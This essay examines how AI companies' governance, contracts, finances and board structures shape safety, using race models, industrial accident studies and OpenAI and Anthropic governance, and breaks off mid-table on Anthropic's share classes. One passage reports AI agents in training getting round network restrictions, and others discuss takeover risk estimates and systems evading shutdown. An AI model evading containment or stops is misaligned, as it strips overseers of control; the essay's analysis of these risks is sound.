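# How company governance and contracts shape AI safety outcomes

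## What does it mean to say that AI safety depends on companies and their contracts?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build the most capable AI models and sell access to them. Most work on the safety of these models has dealt with technical safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering what users send to it, or isolating the environment where engineers test it. Another line of work looks at the companies. Its proponents argue that whether a model is safe in use also depends on who can stop a release, what the supplier's contracts allow, and how much money the supplier will forgo. They are concerned with harms ranging from a user getting help with building a weapon to an AI system that its operators can no longer control.

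### A weak claim and a strong one

People who say that AI safety depends on companies can mean two quite different things.

The weak claim is that a technical measure protects nobody unless someone pays for it, turns it on and keeps it on. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that argues for outside supervisors with the power to halt AI companies, makes nearly the same claim. It distinguishes technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that they should. It argues that institutional control depends on technical control, and that technical control gives little protection without institutional control.

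The strong claim is that organisational choices now explain more of the difference in safety between AI systems than technique does. This is much harder to establish than the weak claim and doesn't follow from it. A filter needs a budget, but that doesn't show that budgets matter more than filters. Because the strong claim is about differences between systems, testing it requires comparing them. If two companies had the same filter and one of them let through far more dangerous requests, the cause would probably be how they ran it. If a badly governed company with a better filter had a safer product than a well-governed one, that would count against the claim.

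The strong claim is about differences between companies, so it could be true and still matter less than it sounds. A technique that every company uses cannot explain why one is safer than another, however much it affects the danger they all pose. Suppose every developer trains its models to refuse in the same way, and the training fails at the same point for all of them. Organisation would then account for most of the gap in safety between companies, but that gap might be trivial next to the risk they share.

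### The engineering background

The weak claim is older than today's AI. System safety, a branch of engineering that grew up around missiles and military aircraft in the 1950s, has long counted managers and budgets among the things that keep a machine safe. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), a standard modern statement of this view, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system that arises from how its parts interact, and accidents as failures of control. Engineers and managers first work out which constraints must hold (for example, a chemical reactor must stay below a certain temperature) and then assign someone or something to enforce each one.

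In Leveson's scheme, the controls form a hierarchy, with legislators and regulators at the top, then company management, then project managers, then operators and machinery. Each level sets constraints for the level below and needs reports back from it. Either can fail at any level. For example, a manager may issue unsafe instructions, or may issue good ones and have no way of learning that the operators ignore them. Leveson thinks it is much better for company management to take responsibility than to rely on government, since management directly controls design and operation.

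She also distinguishes passive controls from active ones. A passive control works by being present. For example, if the circuit for a high-power outlet runs through the door that covers it, opening the door cuts the power. An active control needs someone or something to detect a hazard, measure it, diagnose it and respond, all before the loss occurs. A filter on an AI model is an active control, which is much of the reason for looking at companies.

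In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) applied this way of thinking to AI accidents by comparing a well-known 2016 list of technical safety problems with real cases. One was the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour after the fact, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that "they rarely did so", and gave the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause.

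The Uber crash clearly illustrates the weak claim, since the safeguard existed and hardly anyone used it. It gives the strong claim much less support. Raji and Dobbe picked a handful of cases to fit categories, so their paper can't show how often organisation is to blame, and better pedestrian detection might have saved the woman's life whatever Uber's managers did. Their other driving case, the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, supports the strong claim even less. Investigators blamed the driver's over-reliance on the automation, but also the way the car checked that he was paying attention, and a poor attention check is as much a technical fault as a human one.

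For general-purpose models, the best-known version of the argument is *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published in AI as Normal Technology. They point out that a phishing email is malicious only because of the web page it links to, which the model doesn't have access to when it writes the email. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe the same split in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Traditional engineers assess "downstream" safety in a particular setting, such as a road, while AI developers assess "upstream" safety in the model before anyone knows the setting.

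Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument mainly to misuse, and they allow exceptions. A model should, for example, refuse to produce sexual material involving children, which is harmful however it is used. A reply from the same year, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some interventions do belong in the model and that blanket statements either way don't help. Showing that safety lies partly outside the model also doesn't show that it depends on how the developer is governed, because many of the defences Narayanan and Kapoor favour, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses, belong to neither the AI developer nor its customer.

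### One filter, from research to use

The weak claim is easier to judge using one example, a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Researchers train a second, smaller model, called a classifier, to score how dangerous each request is. If the score passes a set level, the software blocks the request before the main model answers. Suppose the researchers have finished the classifier and it works well in tests.

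Someone has to keep paying for the classifier, because it runs on every request. Anthropic runs a classifier of this kind although it adds about 5% to the cost of running its models, according to Longport, an investment site that summarised a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The 5% figure is Anthropic's own. At that rate, a company that spent $1 billion a year on answering requests would spend another $50 million on a feature most of its customers never notice, using chips that could otherwise serve paying users.

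Someone has to decide how strict a filter for dangerous requests should be. If users send ten million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, a filter that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand will stop 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the filter is relaxed to block only one harmless request in ten thousand, the false alarms drop to about 1,000, but perhaps 25 dangerous requests get through instead of five. These numbers are invented, but any filter that makes mistakes forces a choice of this sort. Researchers can measure the tradeoff, but choosing a setting means deciding how many customers to annoy in order to stop one more dangerous request.

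The same goes for whether the model may be sold at all with the filter in that state. Most leading developers now have a frontier safety framework for such decisions, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when they appear. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's equivalent, and notes that these policies often consider scenarios such as catastrophic cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear harm. The company writes the framework and, unless it invites outsiders in, also runs the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers have a commercial reason not to look hard for ways to misuse their own models, because they may find some they can't fix and would then have to release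 the model knowing that.

A supplier's contracts with customers can also determine whom its safety filters apply to. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that calls safety built into a model a "crude instrument", points out that a public-health agency has good reason to ask about pathogens. A filter can't distinguish the agency's question from a terrorist's if the words are the same, so the supplier may exempt the agency. Their contract determines whether the exemption covers one laboratory or the whole organisation, and whether it expires.

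Negotiations over what a customer may do with a model normally start from the supplier's usage policy, which sets out the permitted uses and is usually part of the contract. A large buyer may ask for looser terms. An any-lawful-use clause lets the buyer use the model for any purpose the law permits, whatever the usage policy says. The Pentagon's demand for such terms led to its public break with Anthropic in February 2026. Even with the broadest possible clause, the supplier's filter can still block uses it permits, unless the contract also requires the supplier to remove the filter.

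Once the model is in use, somebody has to watch for harmful requests that get past the filter. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is far easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from the same account, while the filter must judge them one by one. They also observed in 2024 that nobody outside the companies had reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked. Monitoring requires staff and access. If the model runs on a customer's closed network, as Anthropic's Claude has on classified US military systems, the supplier may not see any requests unless the contract gives it access. Access alone isn't enough, as the Uber case shows.

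Finally, someone may notice something odd. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a case at OpenAI in 2026, drawing on a report by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. AI agents under training and evaluation got round network restrictions. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The safeguard was an isolated test environment rather than a filter, but in Leveson's terms the pattern is the same. Detection worked, diagnosis took about two months, and the response had to wait for it.

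### Authority, contracts and safety cost

People or contracts settle the filter's fate at each of these points, and they do so through three channels, which can fail separately.

AI safety depends partly on who has the authority to say no and whether anyone can overrule them. Company law sets part of this. Anthropic and OpenAI both operate through public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose stated in the charter and the interests of the people the company affects. Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who study corporate governance, write in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that courts generally defer to the board's judgment on where the balance lies. The form therefore seems to let directors put safety ahead of profit without doing much to force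 them. Whether they do so depends on the directors themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues would count a power to stop as real only once someone has used it or tested it in front of outside observers.

Contracts are the second way companies affect AI safety. They set what a customer may do with a model, what the supplier may see, and who can withdraw the model. They matter most when the supplier can detect a breach and the customer can't easily buy an equivalent model elsewhere. If a rival will quickly agree to looser terms, a strict clause keeps the supplier out of uses it objects to but may do little to prevent them.

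The third is how much revenue, speed, computing power or market position a company will give up for safety. The 5% for the classifier is a small, steady sacrifice. A delayed release or a lost government contract is a large one, and how a company handles small sacrifices may be a poor guide to how it will handle large ones. Eldar and Ørberg argue that a company's willingness to make these sacrifices is linked to authority. They think Anthropic's structure makes it harder to present a controversial contract as serving the mission, while OpenAI can describe the income as money for its charitable parent. Their reading is plausible, but a comparison of two companies can't show that legal structure was the cause.

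### The objection from alignment

Many technical researchers would say that a focus on governance and contracts misses the main problem. Aligning an AI system means getting it to reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, and nobody yet knows how to do that for systems much more capable than people. If so, no charter or contract can make such a system safe, because even a well-run company with an independent board, strict contracts and a generous budget would lack an alignment method that works.

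Some of the best support for this comes from inside the companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. In one procedure on Anthropic's alignment research blog, researchers audit a model during training, rewind when they find signs of misalignment, and try again. If this fails repeatedly, they are to change plans and explain as best they can why alignment "doesn't seem tractable". Even critics of the technical focus accept much of the diagnosis. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) quotes the first International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts, on the "highly significant limitations" that the best available technical approaches often have. He concludes that safety needs a wider framing, though the same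 evidence could equally support the conclusion that it needs better techniques.

A company without a working safety method can still choose not to build or release a system, and that choice is entirely institutional. But as Rosenbacke and colleagues stress, each company can slow only its own work. A company that holds back may lose its place at the frontier while a less careful one releases something similar. A decision to stop a system that is already running also fails if the system can evade the stop, and whether it can is a technical matter.

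What the two sides really disagree about, I'd put it, is what extra time and money would buy.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in a world with strong political will and time to spare, and at 75% in one where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. These are one AI safety researcher's estimates. Taken at face value, they imply that the risk varies more than tenfold with how hard institutions try, which sounds like the strong claim. But much of the effort in the better scenarios goes toward securing time and computing power for technical research. If that research came to nothing, most of the gap between 7% and 75% might disappear.

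## Does financial pressure change how much safety a company buys?

Safety takes money and time, so one would expect a company to buy less of it when money is short or a rival is close. Theorists have modelled when a race between companies to build AI makes a dangerous product more likely. Other economists have compared the accident records of airlines, factories and mines with their owners' finances. AI companies are too few and too new for that comparison, so the evidence about them is indirect.

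### Racing when caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned skill level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

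A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The highest skill a team can have is μ. When μ is large, teams differ so much in skill that taking fewer safety precautions rarely changes who wins.

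Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*), so teams choose that level, or complete safety if it is above 1.

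The calculation is longer when teams know something about each other. Putting a few values into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Highest skill (μ) | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
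| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Disaster is less likely when there is less enmity between teams, and when skill matters more. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, but it can help when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that can see a rival close behind also takes risks. AI companies publish test scores with almost every release, which puts them nearer the right-hand side of the table.

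I wouldn't read the percentages as forecasts. The model is a race with a finish line and a single winner. It leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and the only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down. In one respect, though, the model understates the risk, because every team suffers fully from a disaster and takes risks only because it dislikes losing. A company that could cause a disaster and leave other people to bear the harm would take even more risk.

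*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from the ordinary economics of product safety, in which companies make products safer because customers pay more for safe ones, courts make companies compensate victims, and regulators can fine them. All three writers gave OpenAI as their affiliation, so this is partly an AI company's own staff describing its incentives.

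Askell and her co-authors think all of these incentives are weaker for AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and sometimes the developer can't either. The harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and could cost more than the company or its insurer can pay. Competition then reduces spending on safety further, as long as being first is an advantage. They admit that it may not be, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and often do better. They also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't find this plausible.

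Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they haven't raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. In their account, a company has more reason to be careful if it expects others to be careful and gains more when everyone is careful. It also has more reason if it loses little by being the only careful company, gains little by exploiting its rivals' caution, and loses a lot when nobody is careful.

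### A game with two companies

A small example with invented numbers shows how these conditions interact. Two AI companies each choose to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each earns 40. If only one is fast, it earns 70 minus its expected loss from accidents, and the careful one earns 20. If both are fast, each earns 50 minus that loss. A fast company has a 10% chance of an accident. Say an accident costs the company 200, so that the expected loss is 20. A company's earnings are then:

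| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 40 | 20 |
| **Company is fast** | 50 | 30 |

Whatever the rival does, going fast earns 10 more. Both companies therefore go fast and earn 30, when they could both have earned 40.

Being careful is more profitable once an accident costs the company more than 300. The expected loss is then above 30, so a fast company earns less than 40 against a careful rival and less than 20 against a fast one. Between 100 and 300, the companies race even though they would both earn more if both were careful, so they would welcome a way to stop. Below 100 they wouldn't, because two fast companies then earn more than two careful ones. So if nearly all the damage falls on outsiders, the companies don't gain by slowing down together and are unlikely to do it.

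Liability raises the cost of an accident to the company. If courts add 150, the total is 350 and both companies become careful. But an award matters only if victims can prove who harmed them and the company can pay. If victims win half their cases, the award has to exceed 200 to add more than 100 to the company's expected loss. If the company is worth only 250, no award can raise its loss above that, so it stays fast.

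Customers can have the same effect without a court if they pay more for care. If they pay a careful company 15 more, it earns 55 against a careful rival and 35 against a fast one, compared with 50 and 30 if it chose speed. But customers would need to know which company is careful, and Askell and her co-authors doubt that they would.

An agreement to be careful would raise each company's earnings from 30 to 40, but each could still gain 10 by breaking it, even if it trusted its rival to keep it. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it expects to earn 20 + 20*p* from care and 30 + 20*p* from speed, so speed earns 10 more whatever *p* is. A fine of more than 10 would make the agreement hold if every breach were detected. If only half were detected, the fine would have to be more than 20.

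Repetition can deter cheating as a fine would. Suppose the companies play every year and one breach ends their cooperation for good. Cheating gains a company 10 this year and loses it 10 in every later year, so a company that values next year's profit at more than half of this year's will keep cooperating. A company that expects the race to end soon will cheat. Askell and colleagues similarly think that rapid progress in AI would make development more like a game that companies play only once.

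Trust between companies does matter when being careful together earns them an extra reward. If two careful companies each earned 60, perhaps because the public came to trust the whole industry, a company would choose care as soon as it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. Whether meetings and joint statements can achieve much depends on which of these games AI companies are playing, and that is an empirical question.

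Experience in other industries suggests that self-regulation usually needs penalties to work. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects its members' plants and has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can impose sanctions. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had no such backing, and most researchers consider it less successful.

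### Airlines, factories and mines

In these models, no company runs out of money, and a company is careless because it expects moving fast to be profitable. A real company might also be careless because it can't afford to be careful, or because its managers have promised investors that it will meet a financial target.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used the operating margins of 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 to predict their accidents the following year. She controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time that affected every airline. When an airline's margin was one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher, its accident rate the next year was about 7.4% lower. At early-1980s accident rates, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

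Good managers might both make money and avoid accidents, which would link profits to safety even if money itself had no effect. Rose checked this by comparing each airline with itself in better and worse years, and the link got stronger. This is decent evidence that money itself matters. However, her basic estimate is imprecise (a coefficient of −0.97 with a standard error of 0.54), and the effect seemed to come mostly from the smaller airlines. For the six largest, including American, Delta and United, she found no clear effect of profits on accidents. She suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration, their safety regulator, may leave them less choice over safety.

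Workers get hurt far more often than planes crash, so Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, had much more data. They matched US government injury records for 2002 to 2009 with company accounts, covering 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's debt (about 22% of its assets) was associated with an increase in the next year's injury rate of 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries that kept someone off work rose by 6.5%. Debt in later years didn't predict injuries in earlier ones, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

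Companies don't take on debt at random, and Cohn and Wardlaw say that this result alone isn't strong evidence of cause. So they looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons that probably had nothing to do with safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a one-time tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit dried up, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due then.
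- Swings in the oil price changed the cash available to workplaces that had nothing to do with oil but belonged to oil producers.

For each event, the study compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. More cash was broadly associated with fewer injuries, especially at companies with a lot of debt. The study estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow cuts injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. The oil test includes only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies, so I would put little weight on it alone. But the three events hit largely different companies, so an alternative explanation would have to fit all three.

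Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a company's market value was 6.1% lower for each one-standard-deviation rise in its injury rate. If the injuries lowered the value, then companies short of cash were probably skipping precautions that would have paid for themselves. In the two-company game, by contrast, a company always takes precautions that would be profitable. Raising the penalty for accidents solves the problem in that game, but it may do little to improve safety at a company that already has good reason to be careful and can't find the money.

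A company with plenty of cash can also be under pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), Caskey and Ozel compared companies that met or barely beat their forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Injury rates were about 12% higher in the first group, according to their own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Injuries in that group were associated with heavier workloads and with cuts to the kind of spending that covers training and supervision. The comparison can't rule out that managers who chase forecasts are also careless in other ways.

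The link was weaker where injuries cost the company more, as in heavily unionised industries and states with expensive workers' compensation. It was also weaker at companies with a lot of government contracts, since governments often refuse bids from firms with poor safety records. This roughly matches the two-company game's prediction, and it suggests that a large customer can make a supplier safer by taking its safety record into account.

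Earnings targets seem to matter for airlines too. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline's results were close to its profit goal, and the likelihood fell by 7% for every 10% that results strayed from the goal. Airlines far short of their goal were therefore safer than those close to it, which seems to conflict with Rose's finding, although the two studies cover different airlines and decades. Having too little money may affect safety differently from being just short of a goal, so claims that financial pressure makes companies less safe need to specify which is meant.

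Safety can also get worse when business is good. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied US metal mines as world prices rose and fell. Higher prices substantially increased both injuries and breaches of safety rules. When ore is worth more, a mine loses more revenue for each hour of production it gives up for safety. But when a shock brought a mine extra cash without making its output more valuable, injuries fell. Extra cash therefore improved safety, but higher prices also gave mines a reason to hurry, and during price booms the harm from hurrying was larger.

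### The puzzle of private equity

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that worker injuries fell after private-equity buyouts, even though private-equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. The study compared workplaces belonging to 244 listed US companies bought between 1997 and 2007 with workplaces of similar size in the same industries. Injuries fell by 11% to 15% from the four years before a buyout to the four years after it.

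The drop in injuries after buyouts is probably real rather than a result of manipulated records, because government inspectors who arrived without warning also found fewer violations. Injuries fell less after buyouts that used more debt, though that estimate is less precise. Debt therefore still seems to have mattered, but something else must have outweighed it. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners monitored operations more closely and collected more information, sometimes including safety figures. There are also hints in the data that managers stopped worrying about the next quarter's results, but the researchers call any conclusion about this speculative.

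By contrast, Atul Gupta and co-authors estimated in a 2021 working paper that private-equity ownership of American nursing homes raised short-term deaths by about 10% among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people.

The two studies cover different industries and different kinds of harm, so they don't contradict each other. I suspect what matters most is whether the owner loses money when someone is harmed. An injured worker costs the owner compensation, lost output and possibly a fine. Cohn and colleagues also found that companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the owner's most profitable exit. The death of a frail patient is much harder to trace to thin staffing, and families can't easily tell a safe nursing home from a dangerous one.

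Restaurants are a useful test of this guess because the people at risk are customers, but inspectors grade the kitchens. Cohn et al. cite Bernstein and Sheen, who found that restaurants' health ratings improved after private-equity buyouts. This result fits the guess, but three industries are too few to show whether it is right.

### Which of these lessons apply to AI?

A mine in a price boom is the closest match among these businesses to a fast-growing AI company. Safety filters and long tests use chips, so the company gives up little revenue by running them when the chips would otherwise sit idle, and a lot when customers are waiting for them. A release date could also put pressure on staff much as a profit forecast does, because testing is one of the last steps before a launch and one of the easier ones to shorten.

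Most of the measured effects are modest, around 5% to 15% for an ordinary change in a company's finances. Effects of this size matter to the people hurt, but they give little support to the strong claim that organisation now matters more than technique. A pressure that affects every AI company could raise the danger without making any one company stand out, as could a technique they all share.

The larger difficulty is that these studies measure frequent harms. The average workplace in Cohn and Wardlaw's data had about four injuries a year for every hundred workers, so a manager who cut training might see the result within a year or two. An AI catastrophe may have no earlier examples to learn from, and a company could neglect its defences for years without an incident.

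Everyday safety figures can mislead a company about its risk of disaster. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, and investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. A panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker later concluded that BP had taken its declining rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. That rate measured accidents such as slips and falls, which have different causes from explosions. An AI company could similarly get very good at preventing embarrassing answers, which customers notice at once, without getting any better at preventing rare disasters.

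A company's financial incentive to prevent harm also depends on who gets hurt. Workers can join a union, ask for higher pay or leave, but somebody whose hospital stops working after an AI-assisted cyberattack has no contract with the developer and may never learn which model the attackers used. Even with a perfect court system, the developer can lose no more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the expected cost to the company is only $500 million, and a company that cares only about profit will base its spending on prevention on the smaller figure. Insurance would help if someone sold it, but an insurer also has limited funds and would struggle to price an event that has never happened.

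The worst AI disasters would not be external to the company, since a disaster that killed everyone would kill its directors and shareholders too. But directors who fear a catastrophe may still hurry if they think a less careful rival will otherwise win, as in the race discussed earlier between teams that fear both disaster and defeat.

### What AI companies have told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that it has applied to list on Nasdaq. A listing will expose the company to quarterly forecasts of the kind Caskey and Ozel studied.

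There is some evidence that listing a company on the stock market can make it less safe. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found that workplace safety in US coal mines got worse under publicly listed owners, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. The decline was concentrated where managers probably knew much more than shareholders, as seems likely at an AI developer. However, Anthropic's founders and trustees will keep most of the voting power, so outside shareholders couldn't vote the board out for delaying a model. They could still sell their shares, and a lower share price would make raising money more expensive.

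Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power may matter more than its listing. They reportedly come to roughly $800 billion. The company also reportedly warns investors about competition and about incidents that its insurance may not cover. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that his company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The two totals aren't strictly comparable, because such figures can mix binding contracts with plans and may cover different periods.

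A commitment to pay for computing power works much like debt, because the company owes the money whether or not it has a model to sell. If Anthropic's $800 billion commitment were spread evenly over ten years (an illustrative assumption), it would owe about $1.5 billion a week. How much pressure this creates depends on whether the company can cancel, postpone or resell the capacity.

In the two-company game, committing to a fixed bill of 25 doesn't change which choice earns more, because the bill comes off every outcome. But it can put a careful company out of business. If its rival is fast, the careful company earns 20, falls 5 short of the bill, and fails unless it has savings or willing investors. Without the bill, it would only have given up some profit. If both companies are fast, each earns 30 and has 5 left after paying the bill.

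The same contracts could make safety cheaper in a slump. If demand were lower than the company had planned for, it would have computing time it couldn't sell, and could use it to run longer tests or stricter filters at almost no extra cost. But it would also be short of cash for the staff who design those tests. If demand instead exceeded supply, any computing time used for safety would be time the company could have sold.

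## Who inside an AI company can stop a model?

At most AI companies, the chief executive chooses between selling computing time and using it for longer tests, and usually also decides when a model is ready for release. The board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and the shareholders elect the board. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added another body to this chain to protect the company's mission. Google, Meta and xAI have kept the ordinary arrangement.

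### Ordinary control at Google, Meta and xAI

At Google, Meta and xAI, whoever holds most of the shareholders' votes has final authority. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, because many of their shares carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way. xAI belongs to SpaceX, whose recent listing concentrated power in the hands of its chief executive, Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

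Zuckerberg or Musk could therefore stop a model with one instruction, but nobody else at his company could make him do it. A director who wanted to stop a model would have to persuade other directors, whom the controlling shareholder can replace. Google is a little different because Page and Brin don't run it day to day, so its chief executive answers to someone else. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one.

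### How OpenAI's board lost in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI was then a non-profit whose board controlled a profit-making company. No shareholder could vote the directors out, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, had no board seat. Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts how a staff revolt and investor pressure forced the reversal, after which most of the directors who had removed Altman left.

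The board had full legal power over OpenAI, but it couldn't make the staff stay. Most of them threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them and already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk, and the directors gave them very little explanation for firing Altman. Even a board that cared only about safety could reasonably have given in, because otherwise it might have ended up in charge of a company with few researchers while its former staff built similar models at Microsoft, where no non-profit board could stop them.

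The crisis was only an indirect test of whether a board can stop a model. An independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, led to the dismissal, though people still dispute exactly what happened. Employees would also have less reason to leave over a two-month release delay than over losing a popular chief executive and a share sale. But a board's last resort against a chief executive who ignores its instructions is to dismiss him, and in 2023 OpenAI's board had to reverse its dismissal within a week.

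### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had a say because they supervise charities. They agreed not to oppose the change on several conditions:

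- The Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the company's mission, and may not weigh shareholders' returns against it.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require stronger safeguards, and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.
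- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must be people who don't sit on the commercial board.
- OpenAI must tell the Delaware attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee and sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, joined that board in September 2026. He also attends meetings of the commercial board as a non-voting observer. His arrival seems to have given OpenAI the second separate director it needed, about a month before the deadline.

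At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If the Safety and Security Committee disagrees, it can halt the release. If Altman went ahead anyway, the Foundation could replace the commercial board, and the new directors could dismiss him. They would face the same problem as the board that fired him in 2023, but this time the attorneys general could also go to court to enforce their conditions. A lawsuit might take months, though, which would be too late if a dangerous model did its damage within days.

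The committee's power to halt a release partly predates the 2025 agreement. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release, and the agreement turned a power that the company could have withdrawn into a commitment to a state. There is no public record of the committee halting a model. The power may still have an effect, because managers might hold back models that they expect the committee to block, but outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a committee that approved everything.

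Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so they have to check decisions they are responsible for in that role. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mostly handing out grants. But she also thinks directors who hold both jobs would find it hard not to be dazzled by the possible profits.

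The conditions could change too. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) in June expects that Altman may ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price. The attorneys general could refuse, which gives the conditions some protection that a company's own policy lacks.

### Anthropic's trust and its five kinds of share

Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) priced them at $83 and offered about 956 million new ones, enough to raise roughly $79 billion before fees. The public could buy only Class A shares, one of five classes:

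| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Most seats on the board | No |
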